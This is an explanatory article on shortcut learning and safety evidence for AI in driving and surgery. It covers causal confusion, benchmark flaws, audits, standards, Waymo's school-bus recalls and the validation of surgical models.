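Redundancy helps when the backup fails for different reasons than the model does. Two networks trained on the same 1,000 scans would probably both learn the tint, so the second would catch few of the first one's errors. A better backup might be another kind of measurement, such as a laboratory test, or a pathologist who reads the scan before seeing the model's answer. SERC treats fallbacks, alerts and the ability to switch a model off as parts of the design that engineers should be able to trace and audit. A safety case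 needs evidence that each of these works when the model fails.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring compares the model's performance with its requirements while it runs, and can trigger a switch to a backup. Offline monitoring looks for changes that cast doubt on the requirements. In one system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of it on its map of the tissue, an error that accuracy figures would not have shown because the diagnosis was right.

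How quickly monitoring can detect a problem depends on when the right answers become known. A car can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path within seconds, but a missed cancer may not come to light for months. Suppose a hospital scans 2,000 patients a month, of whom 20 have cancer, and the model normally misses two. Six or more misses would happen by chance in only about one month in 90, so they would be a good reason to investigate, but the hospital might not be able to count them until much later. In the meantime, it can watch for changes it can measure immediately, such as in the colours of the scans, the scanner software and the share of positive results at each site. These changes don't prove that the model is failing, but they can show that its working conditions no longer match the ones in the safety case.

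The National Academies recommend that an independent body analyse incidents, including near misses, and that manufacturers then upgrade systems already in use to eliminate the known causes. To trace an incident to a suspected shortcut, investigators need the original input, its metadata, the exact model version, the model's output and a record of what the user did next. They can use explanations to suggest a cause, then test it by editing the input. If the cause is a confounder, the developer needs to collect more cases from the affected group, because a model retrained on the single incident would mostly memorise it. The developer should reserve some of the new cases for testing. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the tests for every group and update the safety case, including any claim that relied on the old model's record in use.

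## Autonomous driving

Developers usually train driving models to imitate human drivers by predicting their recorded actions from the car's sensor data. Anything that accompanies those actions in the recordings can become a shortcut, as the tint did in the tissue scans. Unlike a tissue classifier, a driving model also affects its own later inputs, because its output determines where the car goes and what its cameras show next. Its errors can therefore cause a distribution shift by taking the car into situations that are rare in the recordings.

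An open-loop test compares the model's output with what a human driver did in a recording, without letting the model drive. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. A shortcut can therefore look harmless or even helpful in an open-loop test but still make the model drive badly.

### Braking because the brake light is on

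*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera films both the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on these recordings can predict braking from the light alone. When this model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, but the model brakes only when the light is on, so the car may not stop for a pedestrian. The model treats an effect of braking as its cause, an error researchers call causal confusion.

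De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simple simulated tasks and Atari games, not on a car, and added the expert's previous action to the model's input. In Pong, for example, a small number on the screen showed the last move. The model with the number predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than a model without it, but scored lower when it played.

They also cite Wang and colleagues, who trained two otherwise identical models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with a record of the car's recent positions and one without.

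| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), but the other driving measures differed in the same direction. The extra information improved the open-loop score but made the driving worse. Developers can look for this pattern by training a model with and without a suspect input and letting both versions drive.

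To repair their own models, de Haan and colleagues trained one network while randomly switching inputs off, so that it could act on any subset of them. They had it play using different subsets and kept the inputs associated with higher scores. Thirty inputs have over a billion subsets, so they estimated a separate value for each input instead of trying every combination. This took tens of attempts on two of the simpler tasks.

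The researchers used an explanation to check the repair. In Pong, they replaced the rejected inputs with random values and turned the result back into pictures. Only the number changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place, so the repair had rejected the right thing. But the method needs inputs that separate the number from the ball, or the brake light from the pedestrian. It also has to let bad versions of the model act, which for a car requires a good simulator.

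### Repeating the last action

Two successive camera frames show whether the car is moving, so a driving model can infer the driver's previous action even without a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Suppose the car waits for 20 seconds and then drives for 20, with ten decisions a second. A model that always repeats the previous action gets 399 of the 400 decisions right (99.75%), but it never leaves the light when it drives by itself.

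Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. To detect it, they trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. If the imitator is copying itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to perform worse, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could run it on a car's driving logs.

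A copycat driving model, which repeats its past actions, is most dangerous when the right action changes suddenly. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps into the road, where the copycat brakes late or not at all. Withholding the past actions from the model doesn't solve this because, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), imitators commonly infer them from the images.

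The repairs try to remove the previous action from what the network remembers. Wen and colleagues train a second network to guess the previous action from the first network's internal features, and train the first network to make this guess fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the first has no reason to discard what the two actions have in common. Chuang and colleagues instead train the part of the network that processes past frames to predict

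change = (next action) − (previous action).

At the traffic light, the change is zero except when the light turns green, so copying doesn't help predict that moment. Their method outperformed earlier repairs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, though they acknowledge that the training goal can't guarantee that all information about the previous action is removed.

A related failure, the inertia problem, occurs when a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, observes that each form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or an expensive one, asking an expert what to do in the situations the model gets into. It adds that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form.

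### Planning from the car's own speed

The third well-documented shortcut affected nuScenes, the field's most popular benchmark. It is a collection of recorded drives, and researchers score a planner by how far its path over the next three seconds lies from the human driver's and how often it hits another road user. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two leading planners, VAD and UniAD, with a small network built without cameras. The network received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle (together called ego status) and a command such as "turn left". The paper also added a measure of how often a path hits the edge of the road.

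| Planner | Distance from human path | Collisions | Road-edge hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD told half its real speed | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

A planner with no visual input scored as well on the two usual measures as the best planners that had it. This is mainly because 73.9% of the nuScenes dataset is straight driving, where continuing as before is nearly always right.

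The last two rows are intervention tests on VAD. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its path moved only 9 centimetres further from the human's on average. Giving it a wrong speed had a far larger effect. The blank-image result is still the stronger evidence of a shortcut, because a planner given half the true speed should plan a shorter path. However, on an empty straight road the right path is the same with or without cameras. Collisions and road-edge hits also rose by half or more with blank images, so VAD made some use of its cameras. A better test would blank the images only in scenes where something visible changes what the car should do.

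Li and colleagues also found that their own planner's internal map of the scene was most active ahead of the car when the planner ran without ego status. With ego status, the activity was mostly right around the car and often behind it, which suggests that the planner had learned little from the images.

UniAD has an optional step that adjusts the finished path to avoid other road users. In one version of the planner, this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge hits from 1.72% to 7.83%. A better road-edge score can also be misleading. VAD's score improved when Li and colleagues set its speed input to zero, because a stationary car does not hit the road edge.

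### Newer planners and closed-loop tests

Some newer designs limit how much the planner can use the car's speed. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a design that processes the scene and the car's motion in separate branches before combining them, and reports that it relies much less on this shortcut.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, address confounders in the scene. If other cars mostly brake at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, including empty ones, and react sluggishly to braking elsewhere. Their method is based on a formula from causal statistics called backdoor adjustment:

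P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where S is what the planner sees, Y is the action, Z is the confounder and the sum covers all its values. "do(S)" means that somebody sets S instead of merely observing it.

Suppose intersections make up 30% of driving. When the car ahead brakes, human drivers slow down 90% of the time at intersections and 80% elsewhere. When it doesn't brake, they slow down 60% of the time at intersections and 5% elsewhere. The car ahead brakes 20% of the time, and 75% of that braking happens at intersections. In the raw data, drivers slow down 72 percentage points more often when the car ahead brakes. The formula gives both cases the same 30% share of intersections, which removes the part of the difference due to intersections and leaves about 62 points.

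Real driving data doesn't label the confounders, so Tang and colleagues cluster the internal features of a trained VAD planner and use the cluster centres as stand-ins for contexts. They then train a new model from scratch with modules that subtract whatever the context predicts. They report better planning and more robustness on several benchmarks. But the adjustment is correct only if the clusters capture the real confounders, and the clustering doesn't ensure that they do.

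Planners trained by imitation perform worse in closed-loop tests than in open-loop tests, a drop that *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes to causal confusion. The paper's planner, which learns partly from the perceived scene instead of only from paths driven by humans, clearly beat earlier methods on the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark, but its success rate was only 48.64%. Planners built on vision-language models have since done better in closed-loop tests, but it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have found new shortcuts through language, according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), which still considers shortcut learning an open problem. These are research planners, so their scores are weak evidence of how commercial robotaxis perform.

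### Auditing a finished planner

Retraining doesn't help someone who has to judge a planner that already exists. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, from the carmaker Geely and an affiliated institute, remove each detected object from a planner's internal list in turn and measure how much the planned path changes. High influence alone proves nothing, since a car braking ahead ought to have it. They therefore also calculate from the geometry whether the object could matter:

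plausibility = (detection confidence) × (the larger of path overlap and urgency) × (weight for the type of object).

Urgency is high if a collision is close in time. The suspicion score is influence × (1 − plausibility), and the audit flags objects that score above 0.5. In an artificial benchmark with a planted shortcut, mailboxes beside the road had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.79. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had an average influence of 0.76 and a plausibility of 0.78, which would give a score of about 0.17. A further rule clears any object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. On this benchmark, 95% of the flagged objects were real shortcuts, compared with 34% when the researchers used influence alone.

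Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a public research planner, on 81 real frames. Relevant objects had on average 9.5 times the influence of irrelevant ones. The most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the path about as much as an average relevant one, and they conclude from this that the planner's reliance on spurious cues is occasionally severe. That comparison is biased because it sets the maximum of dozens of objects against an average. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant object in the same frame.

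The bigger weakness is how the audit defines relevance. A school bus stopped on the other side of the road is neither in the car's path nor about to hit it, so its plausibility would be close to zero, but in many places the law requires the car to stop for it. The audit would probably flag a planner that stopped for the bus, and Guo and colleagues' repair, which hides flagged objects from the planner, would make the car drive on. An audit of this kind needs to account for traffic law as well as physics.

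Explanations have demonstrably helped driving research mostly through tests that remove or change a model's inputs and observe how its planned path changes. These tests have exposed a misleading benchmark and located shortcuts in research planners. Using them to approve cars, or to correct cars while they drive, is still a proposal. Explanations that driving models write in words are not a substitute, because studies have found them only weakly connected to the paths those models plan.

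### Standards and rules

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, which deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A planner that has learned a shortcut has no fault in this sense, because it works as trained. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the limits of the intended design. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. In the standard's terms, a shortcut is an insufficiency of the design, and the absence of the confounder can be a triggering condition.

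ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. It defines a life cycle for datasets, in which developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements, design and collect the dataset, verify and validate it, and maintain it after release. They also analyse how flaws in the data could lead to unsafe behaviour. A table of groups would fit here, with rows such as "stopped school bus, oncoming lane, car ahead drives on".

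UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, independent assessment, and indicators that show whether the safety argument still holds once the vehicle is in use. It lists many topics that the argument must address but sets no pass mark for driving performance. All these standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires them, and none prescribes a particular explanation method.

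The binding rules differ by region. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, audits, tests and reporting on vehicles in use. The EU adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. They require the manufacturer to document its safety concept and run a safety management system, which authorities check. The AI Act's data requirements don't apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the EU's vehicle approval laws.

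The United States doesn't require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which don't test how well software drives. Some states require permits for driverless operation. After sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. In January 2026, for example, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that one of its cars had struck a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Under this system, much of the evidence about safety comes from public roads.

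### Miles and crashes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

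Mileage on this scale is now achievable. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, but the software changes sooner than that. The versions with the school-bus defect described below were current for 11 weeks, during which the fleet would have driven at most about 22 million miles.

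Researchers can draw conclusions sooner from less severe outcomes. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers.

| Claims | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

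The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo's claims and treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. At the human rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, which is too few to show whether the cars prevent deaths.

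Company researchers took part in both studies. An independent analysis by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by their circumstances and found that automated vehicles had lower risks in most situations, but 5.25 times the risk at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the risk when turning. The analysis used crash records rather than crashes per mile and covered older systems, so it doesn't contradict Waymo's figures, but splitting results by situation is still the right approach.

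The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is strong for the places and software versions in these comparisons. It doesn't show that the cars handle every situation better, and it doesn't reveal dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a crash.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

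| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 miles an hour, then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
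| 12 January 2026 | A car with the updated software passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall fixed the problem |

Waymo explains the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature predated the release, but the change in prediction exposed the problem. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

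Waymo's account is a much better explanation than a heatmap of the bus would have been. It identifies the decision that went wrong, the release that introduced it and the change that should correct it, so later events could prove it incomplete. A heatmap might have shown that the car had noticed the bus, which was true and would have looked reassuring. The recall report doesn't describe how the engineers traced the cause, so it isn't evidence for any particular explanation method. It also doesn't mention a spurious correlation. The wrong prediction may have rested on one, or the two features may have interacted badly.

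Later incidents showed that the explanation was incomplete. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had said that its updates would solve the problem. The best-documented later case is described in a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers correctly stopped for an oncoming bus in Austin, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

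Here the stored question and answer and the video from the bus show the immediate cause, which differs from the one in the recall. They don't explain why the car was uncertain about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, why the assistant answered wrongly, or why one wrong answer was enough to override what the cameras showed. Replaying the recorded scene with the lights, the stop arms or the passing cars edited out could help answer the first question. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

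NHTSA's query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. The update therefore didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the following year contained roughly 38 school weeks. If the cars met school buses equally often every week, an unchanged incident rate would put about 80% of the incidents after the update, and a rate only a quarter as high would still put about half of them there.

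Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency's public filing hides the total, so the filing can't settle whether the fix worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and the police don't see every pass. Judging the fix requires the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car drove on, before and after each software change.

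Waymo has since recalled its software for other unusual situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. In another case, NHTSA warned that cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo had no remedy ready, so it restricted freeway driving until it could develop one.

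## Surgery

Most AI in the operating room advises the surgeon or analyses a recording afterwards, and very little of it moves an instrument. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon already works from the video of an endoscope, a thin camera inside the body, and a model can use the same video as its main input. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that outline organs and instruments, recognise the phase of an operation, rate the surgeon's skill or detect bleeding. One research model, GoNoGoNet, colours the areas where experts would consider it safe or dangerous to cut.

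Much of this work concerns gallbladder removal, where the most feared mistake is injuring a bile duct. A study of 252 such injuries found that 97% stemmed from a visual illusion that made the surgeon mistake the common bile duct for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. Under the guidelines, surgeons should expose the anatomy until they have a "critical view of safety" before they cut, but audits of videos found that they achieved it in only 9% to 16% of operations. Models can now judge from an image whether the view meets the criteria, and one came close to expert raters.

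Commercial products also help surgeons navigate. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) describes a system for joint surgery that builds a 3D model of the patient's anatomy from MRI or CT scans and overlays it on the live video.

### Confounders in surgical video

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li et al., 2025) presents a list, compiled with 92 experts, of common mistakes in testing surgical models. The list includes spurious correlations with particular endoscopes, surgical teams and operating-room layouts. For example, if the hospital that takes the hardest cases also has the newest camera, a model could learn to predict difficulty from image quality.

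Surgeons' habits can be confounders too. JIGSAWS, a standard dataset for rating skill, contains recordings of eight surgeons who sewed and tied knots with a robot on a practice model. Each surgeon has a single experience label (novice, intermediate or expert), so a model that recognises the surgeon can infer the label. If every surgeon appears in both the training and test data, a model can get a perfect score this way. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, note that models are known to reach the ceiling on this version of the test. They therefore emphasise a version that holds out all of one surgeon's recordings at a time, on which their model was 96.9% accurate. This is a much better test, but only two of the eight surgeons are experts, so when one of them is held out, the model has only the other from which to learn expertise.

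Surgeons usually close the duct to the gallbladder with a clip applier, so a model can recognise the clipping phase of the operation from that instrument alone. This is reasonable for indexing recordings, although it fails at a hospital that closes the duct another way. It would be dangerous in a model that judges whether clipping is safe. Surgeons normally pick up the clip applier once they are satisfied with the view, so in recordings the instrument could predict a good view, much as the brake light predicted braking. But in use, the surgeon needs the model's judgement before picking up the clip applier, and a surgeon who has misread the anatomy will pick it up too. A developer can test for this shortcut by erasing the instrument from images with a good view and adding it to images with a poor one.

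Video also makes test sets look larger than they are. An hour of video at one image a second gives 3,600 images, but they all come from the same patient, surgeon and camera. Reinke and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for models that recognise surgical actions, using 3,946 images from 45 videos. On one measure, the interval became 13.3 times as wide when they took into account which images came from the same video. Since the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent examples, the 3,946 images gave only about as much information as 22 independent ones. Among 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference, the median test set had 22 videos, and only one paper reported confidence intervals.

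### A model that rated surgeons unequally

*Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) studied SAIS, a model that rates short clips of robotic surgery as low or high skill. The clips showed surgeons sewing the bladder to the urethra after removing a cancerous prostate. SAIS rated needle handling (fewer changes of grip are better) and needle driving (smoother movement through the tissue is better). The reference ratings came from trained raters who did not know how experienced the surgeons were.

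| Hospital | Videos | Needle-handling clips | Needle-driving clips | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California (USC) | 78 | 912 | 530 | 19 |
| St. Antonius Hospital, Germany | 60 | 240 | 280 | 18 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital | 20 | 184 | 220 | 5 |

The researchers trained SAIS only on clips from USC, repeating the process with ten random divisions of the data. They then compared groups of surgeons by the share of SAIS's low ratings that were right. A share of 71% means that 29 of every 100 low ratings went to clips that deserved a high one. The table groups surgeons by the number of robotic operations they had performed.

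| Skill and hospital | Up to 100 operations | More than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Needle handling, USC | 71% | 75% |
| Needle driving, USC | 85% | 75% |
| Needle driving, Houston | 57% | 80% |

The accuracy of SAIS's ratings of surgeons also varied with the size of the patient's prostate. In Germany, 80% of its low ratings for needle handling were right when the prostate was small, compared with 93% when it was large. Surgeons rarely choose patients by prostate size, but prostate sizes differ between hospitals, so where a surgeon works could affect their rating.

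Which experience group was disadvantaged depended on the skill and the hospital, so an audit of one skill at one hospital could have identified the wrong group. The measure also depends on how often each group deserves a low rating. In the study's data, 65% of clips from less experienced surgeons deserved one, compared with 45% of clips from the others. If a model rated 80% of low-skill clips and 80% of high-skill clips correctly in both groups, it would give a low rating to 59 of every 100 clips from less experienced surgeons, and 52 of those ratings (88%) would be right. For experienced surgeons, 36 of 47 low ratings (77%) would be right. The difference in how often the groups deserve low ratings could therefore explain much of the gap in needle driving at USC, but probably not the other two gaps, which are in the opposite direction.

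Kiyasseh and colleagues checked whether SAIS was using signs of surgeons' experience as a shortcut. Its outputs still predicted the human ratings after the researchers controlled for experience. When they retrained SAIS with equal numbers of low- and high-skill clips from each experience group, the inequality persisted. Experience is therefore an unlikely confounder, but the checks didn't identify what caused the inequality.

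The researchers suspected that SAIS was relying on irrelevant moments in the clips. Two trained raters marked the frames that justified each low rating, such as the moment when a surgeon fumbled the needle. The researchers then added a module called TWIX to SAIS and trained both together to minimise

(error in the skill rating) + (error in predicting which frames the raters marked).

The paper measures improvement by the share of low ratings that were right in the worst-off group. For needle driving at USC, this share rose by 19% when surgeons were grouped by prostate size and by 20% when they were grouped by cancer severity. When they were grouped by experience, the paper gives the increase as 32% in one place and 20% in another. The 20% figure seems more plausible, because a 32% increase from 75% would mean that 99% of low ratings were right. The AUC for all surgeons rose from 0.821 to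 0.843.

The improvement was smaller elsewhere. For needle handling at USC, the worst-off experience group gained 2%. For needle driving in Germany, the gain for prostate size was 1%, and in Houston the worst-off group's performance sometimes fell.

The researchers also compared TWIX with two other repairs for needle handling at USC. The table shows the average change in performance for the worst-off groups.

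| Repair | Low ratings | High ratings |
|---|---|---|
| TWIX | 3.0% better | 4.0% better |
| More training clips | 3.7% better | 6.7% worse |
| Pre-training on surgical images | 7.7% better | 7.0% worse |

A developer who looked only at the low ratings would have chosen pre-training, which made SAIS's high ratings less reliable for the worst-off groups. A wrong high rating could matter more to patients than a wrong low one if a hospital used the ratings to decide who may operate.

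The experiment shows that human explanations can improve a model's ratings, but not that the model's own explanations are faithful. TWIX learns to predict which frames people would mark, but the skill rating could still depend on other frames. Deleting the highlighted frames and rerunning the model would test this. A companion paper, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, examines whether SAIS's highlights match experts' expectations and are equally reliable for all surgeons. Agreement with experts is useful for teaching, but it isn't evidence that the rating depends on the highlighted frames.

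Kiyasseh and colleagues compared SAIS's ratings with human ratings, not with complications or survival, so the study provides no evidence about patients' health. No hospital used the ratings to decide who could operate. Mascagni and colleagues cite a study of weight-loss surgery in which patients had more complications and deaths if their surgeon's peers had rated the surgeon in the bottom quarter. A link between ratings and outcomes is therefore plausible, but it would still have to be shown for SAIS and these two sewing skills. The Houston results come from only five surgeons, so one unusual surgeon could account for much of the difference between groups.

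### Newer work on explanations and transfer

*SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the image regions that vision-language models appear to use with the locations of the surgical instruments. It applied Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, to video of gallbladder operations. PeskaVLP, a model trained on surgical videos, recognised the hook used to cut tissue fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.74 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed instruments and false alarms). But when it was right, only 6.6% of the most highlighted area lay on the hook. General-purpose models highlighted the instruments more but usually recognised them less well.

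Cheng and colleagues suspect that surgical models use the surrounding tissue as a shortcut, because their training pairs a description with a whole clip rather than a particular instrument. The evidence is suggestive but weak. A hook is small, and even a random heatmap would overlap with it by roughly the share of the image it occupies. They also blacked out the areas highlighted most in the heatmaps for another surgical model, SurgVLP. In 28.2% of the frames where SurgVLP had named the instrument, action and target correctly, the correct combination dropped out of its top five answers. In the rest it stayed in the top five, so the heatmaps often missed something that was sufficient for the answer. This test used only two videos, and a comparison with random black patches would have made it more informative.

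Models also lose accuracy when moved between hospitals. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a phase-recognition model in London, Milan and Beijing, then tested all three on nine London recordings (*Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*).

| Trained in | Accuracy at its own hospital | Accuracy in London |
|---|---|---|
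| London | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Milan | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| Beijing | 89.4% | 62.7% |

The errors were concentrated in certain phases. The Beijing model correctly labelled 97% of the frames in which London surgeons freed the bladder, but it also gave that label to 73% of the frames from the next step, cutting the front of the bladder neck. Another phase lasted 15.9 minutes on average, but the model reported 2.1 minutes. A hospital that used these timings to assess its surgeons would get badly misleading results.

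The surgeons' habits may be part of the cause. All 39 London recordings followed one order of phases, whereas in all 40 Milan recordings the surgeons worked behind the bladder neck before freeing the bladder. A model that uses earlier video to interpret the current image could learn its own hospital's order. But the hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and labels, and the study didn't separate these causes. A developer could separate them by keeping the current images the same and either clearing the model's memory partway through an operation or replacing it with the memory from a different phase.

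The model's design makes such a test easier. Each memory channel keeps its strongest response so far, so researchers can trace that response to a single frame. In a small version of the London model, one channel's strongest response came from the same phase in all nine recordings. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this identifies the frame but not which of its features mattered or whether the model's output depended on that frame. The accuracy figures come from a larger version, with 64 channels instead of eight.

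### Eight pig gallbladders

Surgeons fully control the robots now in clinical use, as Cheng and colleagues note, but researchers have built systems that carry out some steps alone. The best known is SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues presented in Science Robotics in 2025. It learned from recorded demonstrations. One network takes camera images and produces a short instruction in words, and another converts the instruction and images into movements. The researchers tested it on one part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, which involves a sequence of 17 tasks. It completed the sequence without human help on all eight pig gallbladders tested, which had been removed from the body.

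This shows that a robot can perform a long, delicate sequence on real tissue. Eight successes out of eight give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 100% for the success rate. Counting the tasks separately would give 136 successes and a much narrower interval, but that would repeat the mistake of treating images from one video as independent. The interval applies only to similar organs under similar conditions. Tissue outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and there is no patient to suffer a complication.

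Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. A robot would need to perform about 1,000 operations without such an injury, on patients like those it will treat, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher (by the 3/n rule).

Other researchers are working on robots that assist a surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests whether robots trained from demonstrations can manage the thread while a surgeon sews, and concludes that this is feasible. This is a more realistic first use than unsupervised surgery because the surgeon working beside the robot can correct it.

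### Trials in patients

The evidence that AI guidance helps patients during surgery is limited and mixed. One of the most studied products is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists that a patient is about to develop hypotension (low blood pressure). Wijnberge and colleagues (2020) randomised 68 patients in Amsterdam and found that those whose anaesthetists received the warnings had much less hypotension. In a trial of 214 patients by Maheshwari and colleagues (2020), the warnings made no detectable difference, possibly because anaesthetists often didn't act on them.

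The index may also rely partly on a shortcut created by its training data. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) pointed out that its developers had left out examples in which blood pressure was between 65 and 75 mmHg and stayed safe. In the remaining data, a pressure in that range always preceded a dangerous fall, so the current pressure looked like a far better predictor than it is. If the index mostly reflects the current pressure, a simple alarm based on that pressure might work about as well. Comparing the two would test this better than a heatmap of the pressure signal, which would highlight a medically sensible feature.

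Colonoscopy results are another reason not to rely on technical scores. In several trials, AI helped doctors detect more polyps, but Reinke and colleagues describe a randomised trial in community practice where it did not improve the detection of adenomas, the growths that can become cancerous. It also lengthened procedures and increased irrelevant findings.

If the same surgeon operates with and without a model in a surgical trial, what they learn from the model can affect the operations they do without it. Mascagni and colleagues therefore recommend randomising surgeons or whole hospitals, or introducing the model at different hospitals in a random order.

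Bile-duct injuries are also so rare that a trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, and more if it randomised hospitals rather than patients. A trial would need only about 240 patients to detect an increase from 15% to 30% in the share of operations that achieve the critical view of safety. This smaller trial is practical, but it would not show whether better views prevented injuries.

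### What the FDA and the EU require

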